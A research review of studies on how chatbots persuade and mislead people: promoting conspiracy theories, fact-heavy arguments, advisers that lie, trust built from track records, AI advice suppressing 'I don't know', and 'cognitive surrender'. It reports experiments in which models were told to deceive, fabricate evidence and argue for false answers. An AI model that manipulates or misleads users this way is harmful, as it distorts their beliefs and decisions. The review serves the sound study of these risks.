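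The fourth experiment tested four newer models with their normal safeguards in place and allowed them to invent evidence. When told to promote a conspiracy theory, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in it by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 lowered belief by 14.0 points. It followed the instruction in only 21.4% of conversations, argued against the theory in 62.5% and refused in 15.6%. A developer can evidently build a capable model that mostly won't promote conspiracy theories, but those of the other three models had not done so.

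Participants in this experiment also wrote an imaginary social media post before and after the conversation. Arguments against a theory reduced people's willingness to post in support of it by 23.9 percentage points. Arguments in favour had little effect on posting, even with models that clearly raised belief in the theory. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they come to believe.

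Corrections worked well. After hearing arguments for a theory, participants learned that the AI might have misled them, and a second chatbot then rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. However, the correction came immediately, from a chatbot that had the full transcript and knew about the deception. Someone misled at home is unlikely to get such a prompt and thorough rebuttal, and the experiment did not test whether the correction lasted.

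### How a large number of facts persuades people

Hackenburg and colleagues think LLMs persuade mainly by supplying a lot of information that seems relevant. In their 2025 study of 76,977 people, they told models to use various methods of persuasion. Models told to provide facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Models told to appeal to people's moral values did worse than either. Across the methods, each additional checkable factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

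That is a correlation, but experiments that removed the facts support it. In *Just the facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand tested eight versions of a conversation in which GPT-4 argued against conspiracy theories. The chatbot still persuaded people when it was concise and when they knew it was trying to change their minds. It failed only when the researchers told it not to present evidence against the theory. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, found that chatbots campaigning for political candidates also relied on facts and evidence, not all of it accurate. According to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*, removing facts and evidence made those chatbots less than half as persuasive.

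Speed and length also matter, because they determine how many factual claims fit into a conversation. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the LLMs wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made an LLM write replies of human length at human speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and lost its lead over debaters who had since practised against the AI. Because the restriction changed length, speed and the number of claims together, it can't isolate the effect of the claims. But in a separate analysis, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words.

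Liu and colleagues suggest instead that Claude was more persuasive because it sounded more certain. It used words such as "absolutely" and "completely" more often than the human persuaders did, and this statistically accounted for about 1.5 points of its lead of nearly 8. Hackenburg and colleagues' later experiments, from 2026, count against this as a general explanation, because the LLMs used such words less than the humans did and still won. Both analyses are correlational, however, and certainty might matter more in a short exchange about a trivia question than in a 14-minute conversation about policy.

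Claims don't have to be true to persuade people. In the 2026 experiments, people's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). False claims aren't necessarily more persuasive than true ones, however. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to fabricate information in their 2025 study, it became no more persuasive. This was a weak test, because the model's share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. David Rand, who worked on that study, told Scientific American that models start making up claims when they run out of accurate evidence.

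The content of the chatbot's claims probably mattered as well as their number. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to be truthful, its arguments for conspiracy theories became much less effective, although the average number of substantive claims per conversation fell only from 12.6 to 12.0. That average combines arguments for and against the theories, so it may hide a larger change on one side. The likely reason content mattered is that a false theory has fewer convincing true facts in its favour, so a model that can't invent more has less evidence to present.

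It is also unclear how far this explanation applies to the fund experiment, where the only relevant facts were two fees and the amount invested. The chatbot and the human advisers used broadly similar arguments, and differences in argument or language did not account for the chatbot's advantage. Greubel and colleagues then had GPT-5 mini rate how persuasive each conversation was. The chatbot averaged 6.2 out of 9 and the humans 4.7, and these ratings accounted for much of the chatbot's advantage. But the chatbot also ran on GPT-5 mini, so the model may have rated its own style more highly, and the ratings don't explain what made the advice persuasive.

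The effect on political views mostly wears off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the 2026 conversations, the LLMs' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This is less reassuring for choices such as which fund to buy than for opinions, because people may make such choices soon after the conversation and then not revisit them for years.

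## Track record and feedback

Most people in the persuasion experiments used the chatbot only once. Someone who uses the same chatbot every week will see some of its mistakes and might learn to trust it less. Jones and colleagues tested this in four experiments with just over 1,000 participants, some of whom had an adviser that was wrong four times in a row. Participants learned to resist a bad adviser, but only when the researchers told them the correct answers.

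### Five conversations with the same adviser

The experiments used 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. Many of the answers are counterintuitive. For example, a helium balloon inside a car moves forwards when the car accelerates forwards. In a pilot study, students got 47% of the questions right.

The first experiment went like this:

1. The participant answers all 30 questions and rates their confidence in each answer from 0% to 100%.
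2. The researchers pick four questions the participant felt very sure about, two answered correctly and two incorrectly. They add a fifth that the participant felt unsure about.
3. The participant discusses each question for up to five minutes with "an advisor", which is really GPT-4.5, and then answers it again.
4. In the first four conversations, the model argues for the right answer every time, twice or never, depending on the participant's group. In every group, it agrees with the participant's first answer twice and disagrees twice.
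5. In the fifth conversation, it always argues against the participant's first answer. It is therefore right for about half of the participants.

The researchers told GPT-4.5 to win participants over, build rapport and lie if that helped. They told participants only that the adviser might not always be correct.

Jones and colleagues' estimate that about 40% of participants would have switched answers on the fifth question by chance comes from a formula:

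chance of switching = (1 − *c*) ÷ 2

Here *c* is the participant's initial confidence, from 0 to 1. A participant who is certain never switches, while one who is entirely unsure chooses at random and so switches half the time. Confidence on the fifth question averaged 21%, which gives an expected switching rate of (1 − 0.21) ÷ 2, or about 40%.

This baseline is an assumption, because no participant answered the question twice without talking to an adviser in between. If unsure people tend to repeat their first answer, the true figure is below 40% and the chatbot's effect was larger than it appears. Comparisons between the groups do not depend on the formula.

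### Learning with and without the right answers

Participants in the first experiment learned the right answer after each conversation, but those in the second did not. The table shows how many ended up with the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

| | Adviser had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, with feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Experiment 2, without feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |

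When participants received feedback, they followed an adviser significantly more if it had always been right than if it had always been wrong. The good record also made them easy to mislead. When the adviser that had always been right argued for a wrong answer in the fifth conversation, 96% of participants accepted it.

The adviser that was always wrong lost influence as the first experiment went on. It persuaded 56% of the participants it disagreed with in the first conversation, but only 35% in the fourth. The figure then rose to 61% in the fifth, probably because participants were only 21% sure of their answers to that question, compared with about 91% for the earlier ones. They seem to have preferred a bad adviser's answer to their own guess. On a two-choice question, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, because you can pick the other answer, but four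 conversations may have been too few for participants to count on the pattern continuing.

Without feedback, the adviser's record made no detectable difference. However, nearly everyone in the second experiment followed the adviser, so any difference would have been hard to see. The two experiments also took place at different times, with different students.

The third experiment dealt with both problems. Jones and colleagues randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. As the fifth question, they chose one that the participant had already answered correctly and with high confidence (95% on average). The adviser always argued for the wrong answer to this question. About half of the participants talked with the adviser, and the rest saw only a one-line hint from "the LLM Assistant" naming an answer as correct.

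| | Adviser had always been right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, without feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, without feedback | 19% | 16% |

Everyone who followed the adviser here gave up a right answer. By the researchers' formula, fewer than 3% would have done so by chance. With feedback, the adviser that had always been wrong was no longer followed clearly more often than chance, whether it used conversations or hints.

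The ten-point difference between the two conversation groups without feedback could easily be due to chance. With about 50 people in each group, the margin of error is roughly 20 points either way, so a good record might help a little even when nobody confirms it. But an effect close to the 46-point gap seen with feedback is unlikely. Landes and colleagues found something similar with moral advice, where a run of useless suggestions did not reduce an LLM's later influence.

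Overall, conversations persuaded 42% of participants and hints persuaded 17%. The adviser's track record also mattered for hints, and the researchers found no clear sign that it mattered more in conversations. People may have learned how often the adviser was right, without forming a closer relationship with it.

### When the truth was easier to argue for

Participants without feedback noticed some falsehoods. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, the adviser persuaded 81% of those it disagreed with when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. But people who had resisted its false claims were no more sceptical of it in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that they felt sure enough to keep their own answers, but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

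The researchers combined 677 conversations from all four experiments. In each, the LLM disagreed with the participant and its track record could not have biased the comparison. The LLM persuaded participants 81% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 71% when it argued for the wrong one. The researchers estimated that this gap grew with participants' prior confidence, from about 1 percentage point for those who were 50% confident to 17 points for those who were 90% confident.

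Participants who were right were much harder to persuade when they were confident than when they were unsure, while confidence made less difference to those who were wrong. This helps to explain why right advice corrected more people than wrong advice misled in the quiz and fund experiments. The advantage seems to depend on what people already know, not simply on true arguments being better, since true arguments did not work better on people who were unsure.

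But knowledge alone was not enough. Among people who saw only hints and got no feedback, wrong hints worked at least as well as right ones (32% and 25%), even though they were confident. People seem to need an argument they can compare with what they know.

Part of the advantage may have come from the model giving up. In the fourth experiment, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 gave up in 8% of the conversations in which they had to defend a wrong answer, but in only one of the 1,467 in which they had to defend a right one. Nearly half of these failures involved a puzzle about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10. The model had to claim that the jar was half full on day 5, when the answer is day 9. Without the conversations in which the model gave up, the overall advantage fell just short of statistical significance, but it still grew with participants' confidence.

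Most people will not have this protection when they need it, because they tend to ask chatbots about things they do not know. Participants' confidence was also a poor guide on these questions, since 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

### Human advisers with the same record

In the fourth experiment, the researchers recruited adults online instead of students, and the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant. This time, everyone being advised received feedback. The adviser had been right in either all four earlier conversations or two of them.

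Across all five conversations, people ended up with the LLM's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. These figures include conversations in which the adviser agreed with the participant from the start. In the fifth conversation, where the adviser and participant always disagreed, the figures were about 71% and 48%.

A perfect record made the LLM more persuasive but had no clear effect for human advisers. In the fifth conversation, the LLM persuaded 90% of participants if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

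The human advisers' arguments may have undermined their good record. They often had to defend answers they did not understand, and 35% of their conversations in support of a right answer contained a false statement, compared with 5% of the LLM's. One human adviser said that helium makes a balloon "defy gravity". Participants recognised that human advisers with a perfect record had rarely been wrong, but still rated them less reliable than the LLM (4.3 out of 7, compared with 5.4). Human advisers who knew the subject might have gained more trust from being right.

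Being right appeared to help human advisers more than it helped the LLM. Human advisers succeeded 65% of the time with right answers and 33% with wrong ones, compared with 78% and 63% for the LLM. The experiment was too small to establish that the benefit of being right differed between them.

### Why trust falls more easily than it rises

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in LLMs starts high and is lost rather than gained. In the first conversation of the fourth experiment, the LLM persuaded 83% of the people it disagreed with. After it had given four right answers, it persuaded 90%, which was not a significant increase.

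*Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) found a similar imbalance with human advisers. People formed opinions of advisers quickly, and a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain.

A simple model of learning shows how this can happen. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, assume that people change their trust after each answer in proportion to how surprised they are:

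change in trust = learning rate × (outcome − expected chance of being right)

The outcome is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. Suppose someone thinks an AI has an 83% chance of being right. A right answer gives a surprise of 1 − 0.83 = 0.17, and a wrong answer gives 0 − 0.83 = −0.83. With the same learning rate for both, one mistake reduces trust about five times as much as one success increases it. (The model measures trust on a scale of log odds, so the change in percentage points is smaller than these numbers suggest.)

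Saying that trust is lost rather than gained overstates Jones and colleagues' results. In their third experiment, 67% of participants who had received feedback followed the adviser that had always been right, compared with 38% of those who had not, so confirmation that the adviser was right apparently increased trust. The comparison in the fourth experiment was also slightly unfair, because the LLM argued for the right answer more often in the first conversation than in the last. When the researchers compared more similar conversations, its success rose from 74% to 90%, although another way of adjusting for the difference gave a less certain result. A good record cannot increase trust much when four in five people already follow the advice of a stranger.

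Li and Steyvers also tested how well people learn from feedback when an AI misstates its confidence. They showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, then an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, along with its stated confidence. Participants judged whether the AI was right and then immediately learned the answer. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the AI's stated confidence was the only useful clue.

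Participants learned to discount an overconfident AI, judging it correctly 55% of the time in the first ten trials and 87% in the last ten. They found it much harder when the AI was more likely to be right when it claimed to be less confident. Accuracy then rose from 42% to 69%, and 44% of participants had not clearly learned the pattern by the end of 50 trials. This difficulty in reversing a source's signals may also help explain why so few of Jones and colleagues' participants treated an always-wrong adviser as a guide to the opposite answer.

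People who know how good an adviser is do not always use that knowledge. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026) reports University of Milano-Bicocca experiments with seven artificial advisers. Participants adjusted to each adviser's quality but had trouble applying what they knew about an adviser in general to a particular decision. They might accept that the adviser usually knew better but think that this case was an exception. They relied too little on good advisers, whereas many of Jones and colleagues' participants relied too much on bad ones. One likely reason for this difference is that an LLM in conversation can argue for its advice.

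### Mistakes and deliberate deception

After the conversations, Jones and colleagues asked participants how likely it was that the adviser had made errors, and how likely that someone had instructed it to argue for a wrong answer. In the first experiment, participants whose adviser had always been wrong rated these possibilities 5.7 and 5.9 out of 7 on average. The researchers conclude that people are poor at telling ignorance from malice.

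The ratings show only that participants did not favour one explanation much over the other. Participants could agree with both, and they had been told in a consent form that the study involved some deception. The ratings do not show that participants missed the deception, since 5.9 is a high score.

It would have been hard for them to do better, because a false claim about a helium balloon looks the same whether the model is mistaken or lying. An adviser that guessed would be wrong four times in a row only one time in 16, but an honest adviser with common misconceptions could easily fail on questions this counterintuitive. The difference affects whether people should keep using the chatbot. One that makes honest mistakes about physics may still be useful for other subjects, while one set up to mislead is not safe to rely on for anything that matters to the person who set it up.

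### How people learned about human advisers without feedback

Older studies found that people could learn which advisers were better without being told the right answers. In one, as Jones and colleagues describe it, Yaniv and Kleinberger asked people when historical events happened and gave them an adviser's estimate with a range. Even someone who did not know the exact year the US constitution was signed (1787) could tell that an adviser who said 1450 was a poor one. A very wide range also suggested that the adviser was unsure. A choice between two answers gives fewer such clues, and an LLM can make a strange answer sound reasonable.

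*The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2018) used a two-choice task, so the number of possible answers cannot be the whole explanation. In the first experiment, 46 people judged which of two boxes contained more dots, heard an adviser's recorded opinion, and could then change their answer. Two of the four advisers were right 80% of the time and the other two 60% of the time, and each appeared 100 times. The more accurate advisers had more influence, even among the half of participants who never learned whether a particular answer was right.

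Pescetelli and Yeung think people used their own confidence as a substitute for feedback. If you are sure of your answer and an adviser disagrees, the adviser is probably wrong. Even without considering confidence, you can learn something from how often you agree. If you are right with probability *a* and the adviser with probability *b*, and your errors are independent, then on a two-choice question

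chance of agreeing = *a* × *b* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *b*)

The participants were right about 71% of the time, so they would agree with an 80% accurate adviser on about 63% of trials and with a 60% accurate one on about 54%. The difference is small, but people may notice it over 100 trials.

If *a* is 0.5, the formula gives 0.5 whatever the value of *b*, so agreement provides no information about the adviser. Jones and colleagues created this situation. Participants got half of the first four questions wrong, and every adviser agreed with them half the time. Participants could not rely on their confidence either, because they felt sure of their wrong answers too. The experiments therefore show that people do not learn when the usual clues are missing, which is narrower than showing that they cannot learn without feedback.

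In everyday use, people could catch a chatbot's mistakes on subjects they know well. But people who judge advisers by whether they agree with them also come to trust advisers who share their errors. A chatbot that tends to go along with its users, as the one in Maier and colleagues' donation experiment did, could therefore earn trust without being accurate.

### How closely this resembles ordinary use

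Participants in Jones and colleagues' first three experiments were psychology students with an average age of about 21. The fourth experiment used a broader group of adults, but everyone who received advice also got feedback, so the evidence that people fail to learn without feedback comes entirely from students. The researchers did not pay participants for right answers, and conversations in the first experiment lasted an average of 1.2 minutes. People with more to lose might question an adviser more closely. Participants who reported expertise in physics, logic or probability were not clearly harder to persuade, although people who enjoyed effortful thinking were somewhat more resistant.

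The model's instructions to defend its position probably made its errors harder to detect, since an ordinary chatbot may correct a mistake when a user objects. When the model did stop defending its position, its success rate with participants who disagreed fell from 71% to 8%.

Real chatbots give people far fewer chances to learn than the experiments with feedback did. If a chatbot gets one answer in 20 wrong, someone who checks every answer will need about 80 questions to find four errors, and someone who checks one in ten will need about 800. For financial decisions and many medical diagnoses, the right answer may not be known for months, if ever.

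### When an AI sometimes declines to advise

A chatbot's record includes the questions it leaves unanswered. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested whether withholding some advice changes how people respond to the rest. Their 455 participants made eight personal-finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card, and never learned whether they had chosen well. Each decision had two good options and two or three poor ones.

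One group received advice every time. The researchers told the other group that the AI would give advice when it judged that its input would help. This group saw only "No advice available" for two randomly chosen decisions. Both groups then received the same kind of advice on the last two decisions. The table shows how often they switched to the recommended option.

| | AI always advised | AI sometimes declined |
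|---|---|---|
| People who rated their financial skills highest (top 30%) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The effect of declining differed significantly between people who were more and less confident in their own skill, although the fall among less confident people could be due to chance. How well people actually chose before seeing the advice made no clear difference to the effect.

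Withholding some advice seems to have stopped people who rated their skills highly from losing interest in what the AI advised. When these participants had first chosen a poor option, their acceptance of the advice fell from 56.7% early in the experiment to 41.4% later if the AI always gave advice, but rose from 60.6% to 67.2% if it sometimes withheld it. All of the advice was good and nobody received feedback, so people can evidently become less willing to follow an AI without any sign that it has made a mistake.

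Wolczynski and colleagues think constant advice tired out confident people because they had to keep weighing it against their own judgment. These participants did report less mental effort when the AI sometimes declined to give advice (2.1 out of 5, compared with 2.6). But the researchers estimate that this difference in effort explains only about 2.3 percentage points of the 15-point increase in acceptance.

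Another possibility is that the constant advice annoyed people. When one group saw no advice, the other group saw a recommendation for one of the two good options, even if the participant had already chosen the second good option. Confident people may have disliked an AI telling them to change a good answer. The researchers found no sign that participants who met more disagreement followed later advice less, but this was a weak test because only 115 participants were in the high-confidence category.

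The AI's advice was always good, so the experiment could not test whether declining helps people reject bad advice. The AI also declined at random, which removed the main reason for building an AI that sometimes declines. An AI that declined when it was likely to be wrong would give more accurate advice the rest of the time, and people would know from its silence which questions needed more care.

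## Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

Most of the experiments so far did not let participants decline to answer, so they could not show whether advice makes people less willing to admit that they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) let participants decline any question. Many did when they worked alone, but very few did when they could get an answer from an AI.

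### Film questions that the model got wrong

In five experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues asked 3,132 people the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* and the vehicle Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. People rarely write about such details, so a model that learns from text tends to make them up. Participants could type an answer, leave the box blank or write something like "I don't know". The researchers counted the last two as suspending judgment and a hesitant guess such as "green?" as an answer.

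Some participants had no AI, while others could get advice from Step 3.5 Flash, a model whose name they never saw. The researchers chose questions the model nearly always got wrong, so that following its advice would usually not help. In Study 1a, participants queried the live model, which failed to respond about 10% of the time. In the later studies, they saw one of three answers the researchers had recorded from the model for each question.

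| | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1a, live model | 35.7% | 6.4% |
| Study 1b, recorded answers | 43.6% | 2.6% |
| Study 2, unpaid | 17.3% | 1.4% |
| Study 2, paid for accuracy | 21.1% | 1.8% |
| Study 3, unpaid | 31.7% | 1.7% |
| Study 3, paid for accuracy | 40.7% | 7.8% |
| Study 4, advice shown automatically, unpaid | 34.5% | 1.2% |
| Study 4, advice shown automatically, paid | 39.3% | 7.1% |

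In Studies 1 to 3, participants chose whether to ask for advice, and in the unpaid groups of Studies 2 and 3 they asked for it on more than five of the six questions. In Study 4, the advice appeared automatically beside every question, as AI summaries do in search results. Participants declined to answer about as rarely as in the earlier studies, so the effect doesn't depend on people asking the AI for advice.

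Among participants without AI, fewer declined to answer in Study 2 than in the other studies. Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that participants guessed more because they had to rate their confidence after each question. The researchers dropped the ratings from Study 3, and declining became more common again.

### Fewer right answers, given with more confidence

If the advice had only led people to answer questions they would otherwise have skipped, they would have given more wrong answers and just as many right ones. In fact, they gave fewer right ones. In Study 3, the answers broke down like this, with the wrong answers calculated as whatever was left over:

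| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, unpaid | 27.8% | 40.5% | 31.7% |
| AI, unpaid | 10.5% | 87.8% | 1.7% |
| No AI, paid | 26.9% | 32.4% | 40.7% |
| AI, paid | 16.0% | 76.2% | 7.8% |

Among unpaid participants, the share of right answers fell by more than 17 percentage points with AI. Some must therefore have given the AI's wrong answer to questions they would have got right by themselves. Results were similar in the unpaid groups in Study 2 (27.6% right without AI and 10.0% with it) and Study 4 (27.1% and 7.2%).

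Unpaid participants with AI got between 7% and 11% of answers right, about the same as if they had copied every suggestion. The researchers accepted one of the 18 recorded suggestions as correct, that the turtle in the animated film *Momo* is green. Another suggestion was that the *Bend It Like Beckham* team wears white with dark blue trim. The full answer is white and red, but the researchers also accepted "white". Copying everything would therefore have produced 6% to 11% right answers, depending on how the researchers marked the uniform.

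Only Study 2 measured confidence. Without AI or payment, participants' confidence averaged 29.6 out of 100, close to the 27.6% they got right. With AI it averaged 75.9, while they got 10.0% right. (The average without AI is a little hard to interpret, because people also rated their confidence after declining.)

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that seeing a fluent answer lowers how sure people need to feel before they respond. But AI may instead make people feel surer without changing how sure they need to be. Someone who answers whenever they feel at least 50% sure will answer far more often once an AI has made them feel 76% sure. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to compare people who feel equally sure with and without AI, and see whether those with AI still decline to answer less often.

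The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (2026) presents results from different studies as if they came from one experiment. The fall in the rate of declining to answer, from 44% to 3%, is from Study 1b. The fall in accuracy, from 27% to 9%, combines the unpaid groups of Studies 2 to 4. The rise in confidence, from 30% to 76%, is from Study 2. The article also reports that payment raised the rate of declining from 3% to 8%. The 8% matches Study 3, but the unpaid rate in that study was 2%. In Study 2, payment made no detectable difference to the rate.

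### Paying people to be right

Without payment, a wrong answer cost participants nothing, so they had no financial reason to decline. In the paid groups of Studies 2 to 4, they earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. If *p* is the chance that an answer is right, the expected payment for giving it is

0.10 × *p* − 0.10 × (1 − *p*) = 0.10 × (2*p* − 1) dollars

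This is positive only when *p* is above 0.5, so people should decline whenever they think they are more likely to be wrong than right.

Participants with AI fell well short of this. Under the payment rule, declining all six questions in Study 3 would have cost nothing, but the average paid participant would have lost about 36 cents with AI and about 3 cents without it.

Payment made people more careful with the AI. It reduced the average number of times they asked for advice from 5.44 to 4.93 out of six in Study 2, and from 5.27 to 4.53 in Study 3. Their accuracy with AI rose by 5.5 to 7.3 percentage points across all three studies. In Study 4 nobody could avoid the advice, so the improvement must have come from people rejecting answers they had been shown. The researchers did not record whether those people looked up the answer elsewhere.

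Payment did less for people without AI. It raised their accuracy in Study 2, from 27.6% to 33.4%, but not in Study 3 or 4. This makes sense if payment mainly made participants more willing to trust their own memory over the AI's answer, since people without AI had no such answer to reject.

Payment had a smaller and less consistent effect on how often participants declined to answer. In Study 2, the payment was mentioned only once, at the start, and made no clear difference. In Study 3, participants saw a reminder of it before every question, and payment raised the rate of declining by 8.9 points without AI and 6.2 points with it. In Study 4, the increase was clear only with AI. In every study, paid participants with AI still declined far less often than unpaid participants without it.

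Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that payment would make people decline to answer more often, but that having AI would weaken this effect. They found no such interaction in any of the three studies and concluded that AI and payment acted largely independently, but the data are too imprecise to establish this. The margin of error on the interaction was about 7 to 8 points either way, while the effect of payment without AI was only 4 to 9 points, so AI could have removed most of that effect or none of it. The payments were also small, so the studies can't show what people would do with more to lose.

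### Reasoning problems and "cognitive surrender"

The film experiments used advice that was nearly always wrong. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used a chatbot that was right about half the time, which makes it possible to compare what people gained from good advice with what they lost from bad advice. Its three experiments and a small online replication of the first had 1,372 participants in total.

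Participants answered seven questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants with AI could consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o as often as they liked. For each problem, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation.

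In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 had access to the chatbot. Those with access consulted it on slightly more than half of the problems. When they did, they followed its advice 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong, a difference of only 12.9 percentage points.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. They distinguish it from "cognitive offloading", where people use a tool for part of a task but keep thinking for themselves. In their analysis of all the experiments, they counted following wrong advice as surrender, and rejecting it and then solving the problem as offloading. When people consulted the chatbot and got a wrong answer, they surrendered 73.2% of the time.

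The label goes beyond what the experiment measured. A participant may have read the explanation, thought about it and still found it convincing, which is quite likely with problems designed to have a tempting wrong answer. In the data, that participant looks the same as one who copied the answer without thinking.

The 79.8% figure also overstates how often the chatbot changed people's answers, because some people would have chosen the tempting answer anyway. People working alone got 45.8% of the problems right, compared with 31.5% for people whose chatbot was wrong, a drop of 14.3 points across all problems. The second group consulted the chatbot on 52.8% of these problems. If the chatbot affected only those answers, it turned a net 27% or so of them from right to wrong (0.143 ÷ 0.528). That is still a substantial effect, but only about a third of the follow rate.

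Access to the chatbot raised average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%. People who had received more wrong answers were not clearly less confident. Participants were more likely to follow wrong advice if they said they trusted AI more, and less likely if they did better on a short intelligence test.

### Time pressure, payment and feedback

In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per problem. Time pressure lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6% without the chatbot and from 51.9% to 38.9% with it. It did not clearly change how selectively people followed advice. Under time pressure, participants who consulted the chatbot at least twice still got 71.3% of problems right when the chatbot was correct, but only 12.1% when it was wrong. These participants chose to use the chatbot, so their own traits may explain part of the difference between them and other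 participants.

In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants could earn 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer. They also learned after each problem whether they had been right.

| | No payment or feedback | Payment and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Follow rate, right advice | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Follow rate, wrong advice | 80.0% | 57.7% |
| Discernment | 7.6 points | 34.5 points |
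| Accuracy without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Accuracy when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Accuracy when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |

This is a much larger improvement in discernment than any explanation or change of wording produced in the earlier experiments. The same group got both payment and feedback, so we can't tell which was responsible. Feedback may well have mattered more, since it showed people that the chatbot made mistakes, and Jones and colleagues found that people learned to resist a bad adviser only when they received feedback. Payment on its own had modest effects in the film experiments, though those questions were harder to work out by reasoning.

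The improvement did not make wrong advice less harmful. People without payment or feedback scored 11.7 points lower when the chatbot was wrong than when they had no chatbot, and people with both scored 18.7 points lower. The difference between these drops could be chance, because each participant solved only one problem without the chatbot. But payment and feedback also made people better at solving problems alone, so wrong advice could lower their scores further.

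### Whether deferring is reasonable

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that, because their AI was usually wrong, participants' failure to decline "cannot be explained as sensible delegation to a reliable tool". That doesn't follow, because whether trusting advice is reasonable depends on what people know when they receive it. These participants did not know which model they were using, or that the researchers had picked questions it would get wrong. Under the payment rule, anyone who thought the model was right more than half the time would expect to earn more by answering than by declining. Paid participants with AI in Study 2 had an average confidence of 73.5, so answering fitted what they believed, and their mistake was being so confident.

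*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* supports this objection. It defines the right amount of reliance as how often a rational person with the same information would choose the AI's answer over their own when the two differ. Such a person will sometimes follow advice that turns out to be wrong, so doing so is not in itself evidence of overreliance. The framework also measures mistakes by how much they worsen results on average, so choosing the answer less likely to be right matters little if the two were almost equally likely to be right.

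Shaw and Nave accept that surrender "is not inherently irrational", and their results give this more support than the word suggests. In the first experiment, people with the chatbot averaged about 51% across problems where it was right and problems where it was wrong, compared with 45.8% for people working alone. They did at least as well with a chatbot that was wrong half the time as with none. Right advice raised accuracy by 25.2 points and wrong advice lowered it by 14.3. If people behaved the same way at other error rates, having the chatbot would help on average as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time:

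14.3 ÷ (25.2 + 14.3) = 0.36

The results on the film questions might also have been very different with another model. In July 2026, Marcoccia and colleagues asked three newer models the same questions and printed the answers. By the researchers' own list of acceptable answers, ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each got five of the six right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got three right. It answered that the figurehead on the pirates' ship in *Asterix* varies from book to book, and it described a green turtle as purple. All three models got Monica's car wrong. Together, they got 13 of 18 answers right (72%), while people without AI got about 27% right. Someone who copied these models would have done much better than someone who relied on memory or declined to answer.

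The experiments therefore can't show that people are generally wrong to answer with an AI's help. They do show that people failed to notice a subject on which the AI was weak, even when they stood to lose money. Accurate models have weak subjects too, as Monica's car suggests, and on those subjects people will be misled if they believe the model is usually right. Marcoccia and colleagues note that nobody has yet tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the advice is usually right. They probably would, since these participants could tell so little about the quality of the advice.

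*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) describes the philosophical argument that if an adviser reliably does better than you, you should replace your judgment with the adviser's, because mixing the two will make you less accurate than relying on the adviser alone. Suppose you are right on 60% of two-choice questions, an AI is right on 90%, and your errors are independent. The AI is right and you are wrong on 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% of questions, and the reverse happens on 0.1 × 0.6 = 6%. The AI is therefore right in 36 of every 42 disagreements, or 86%. If you overrule it without a specific reason to think it has made a mistake, you will usually be wrong.

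The argument is weaker when you know something about the particular question. If you are 95% sure of an answer, and such certainty is usually justified, the same calculation favours you about two to one. Lange rejects complete deference partly for this reason. An AI may not have taken everything you know into account, and its good record can make it seem infallible. Lange proposes deferring by default to an AI with a well-established advantage, but not in four cases:

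- The question falls outside the area in which the AI has proved reliable.
- There is evidence that the AI is biased or keeps making mistakes.
- An equally reliable person or AI disagrees.
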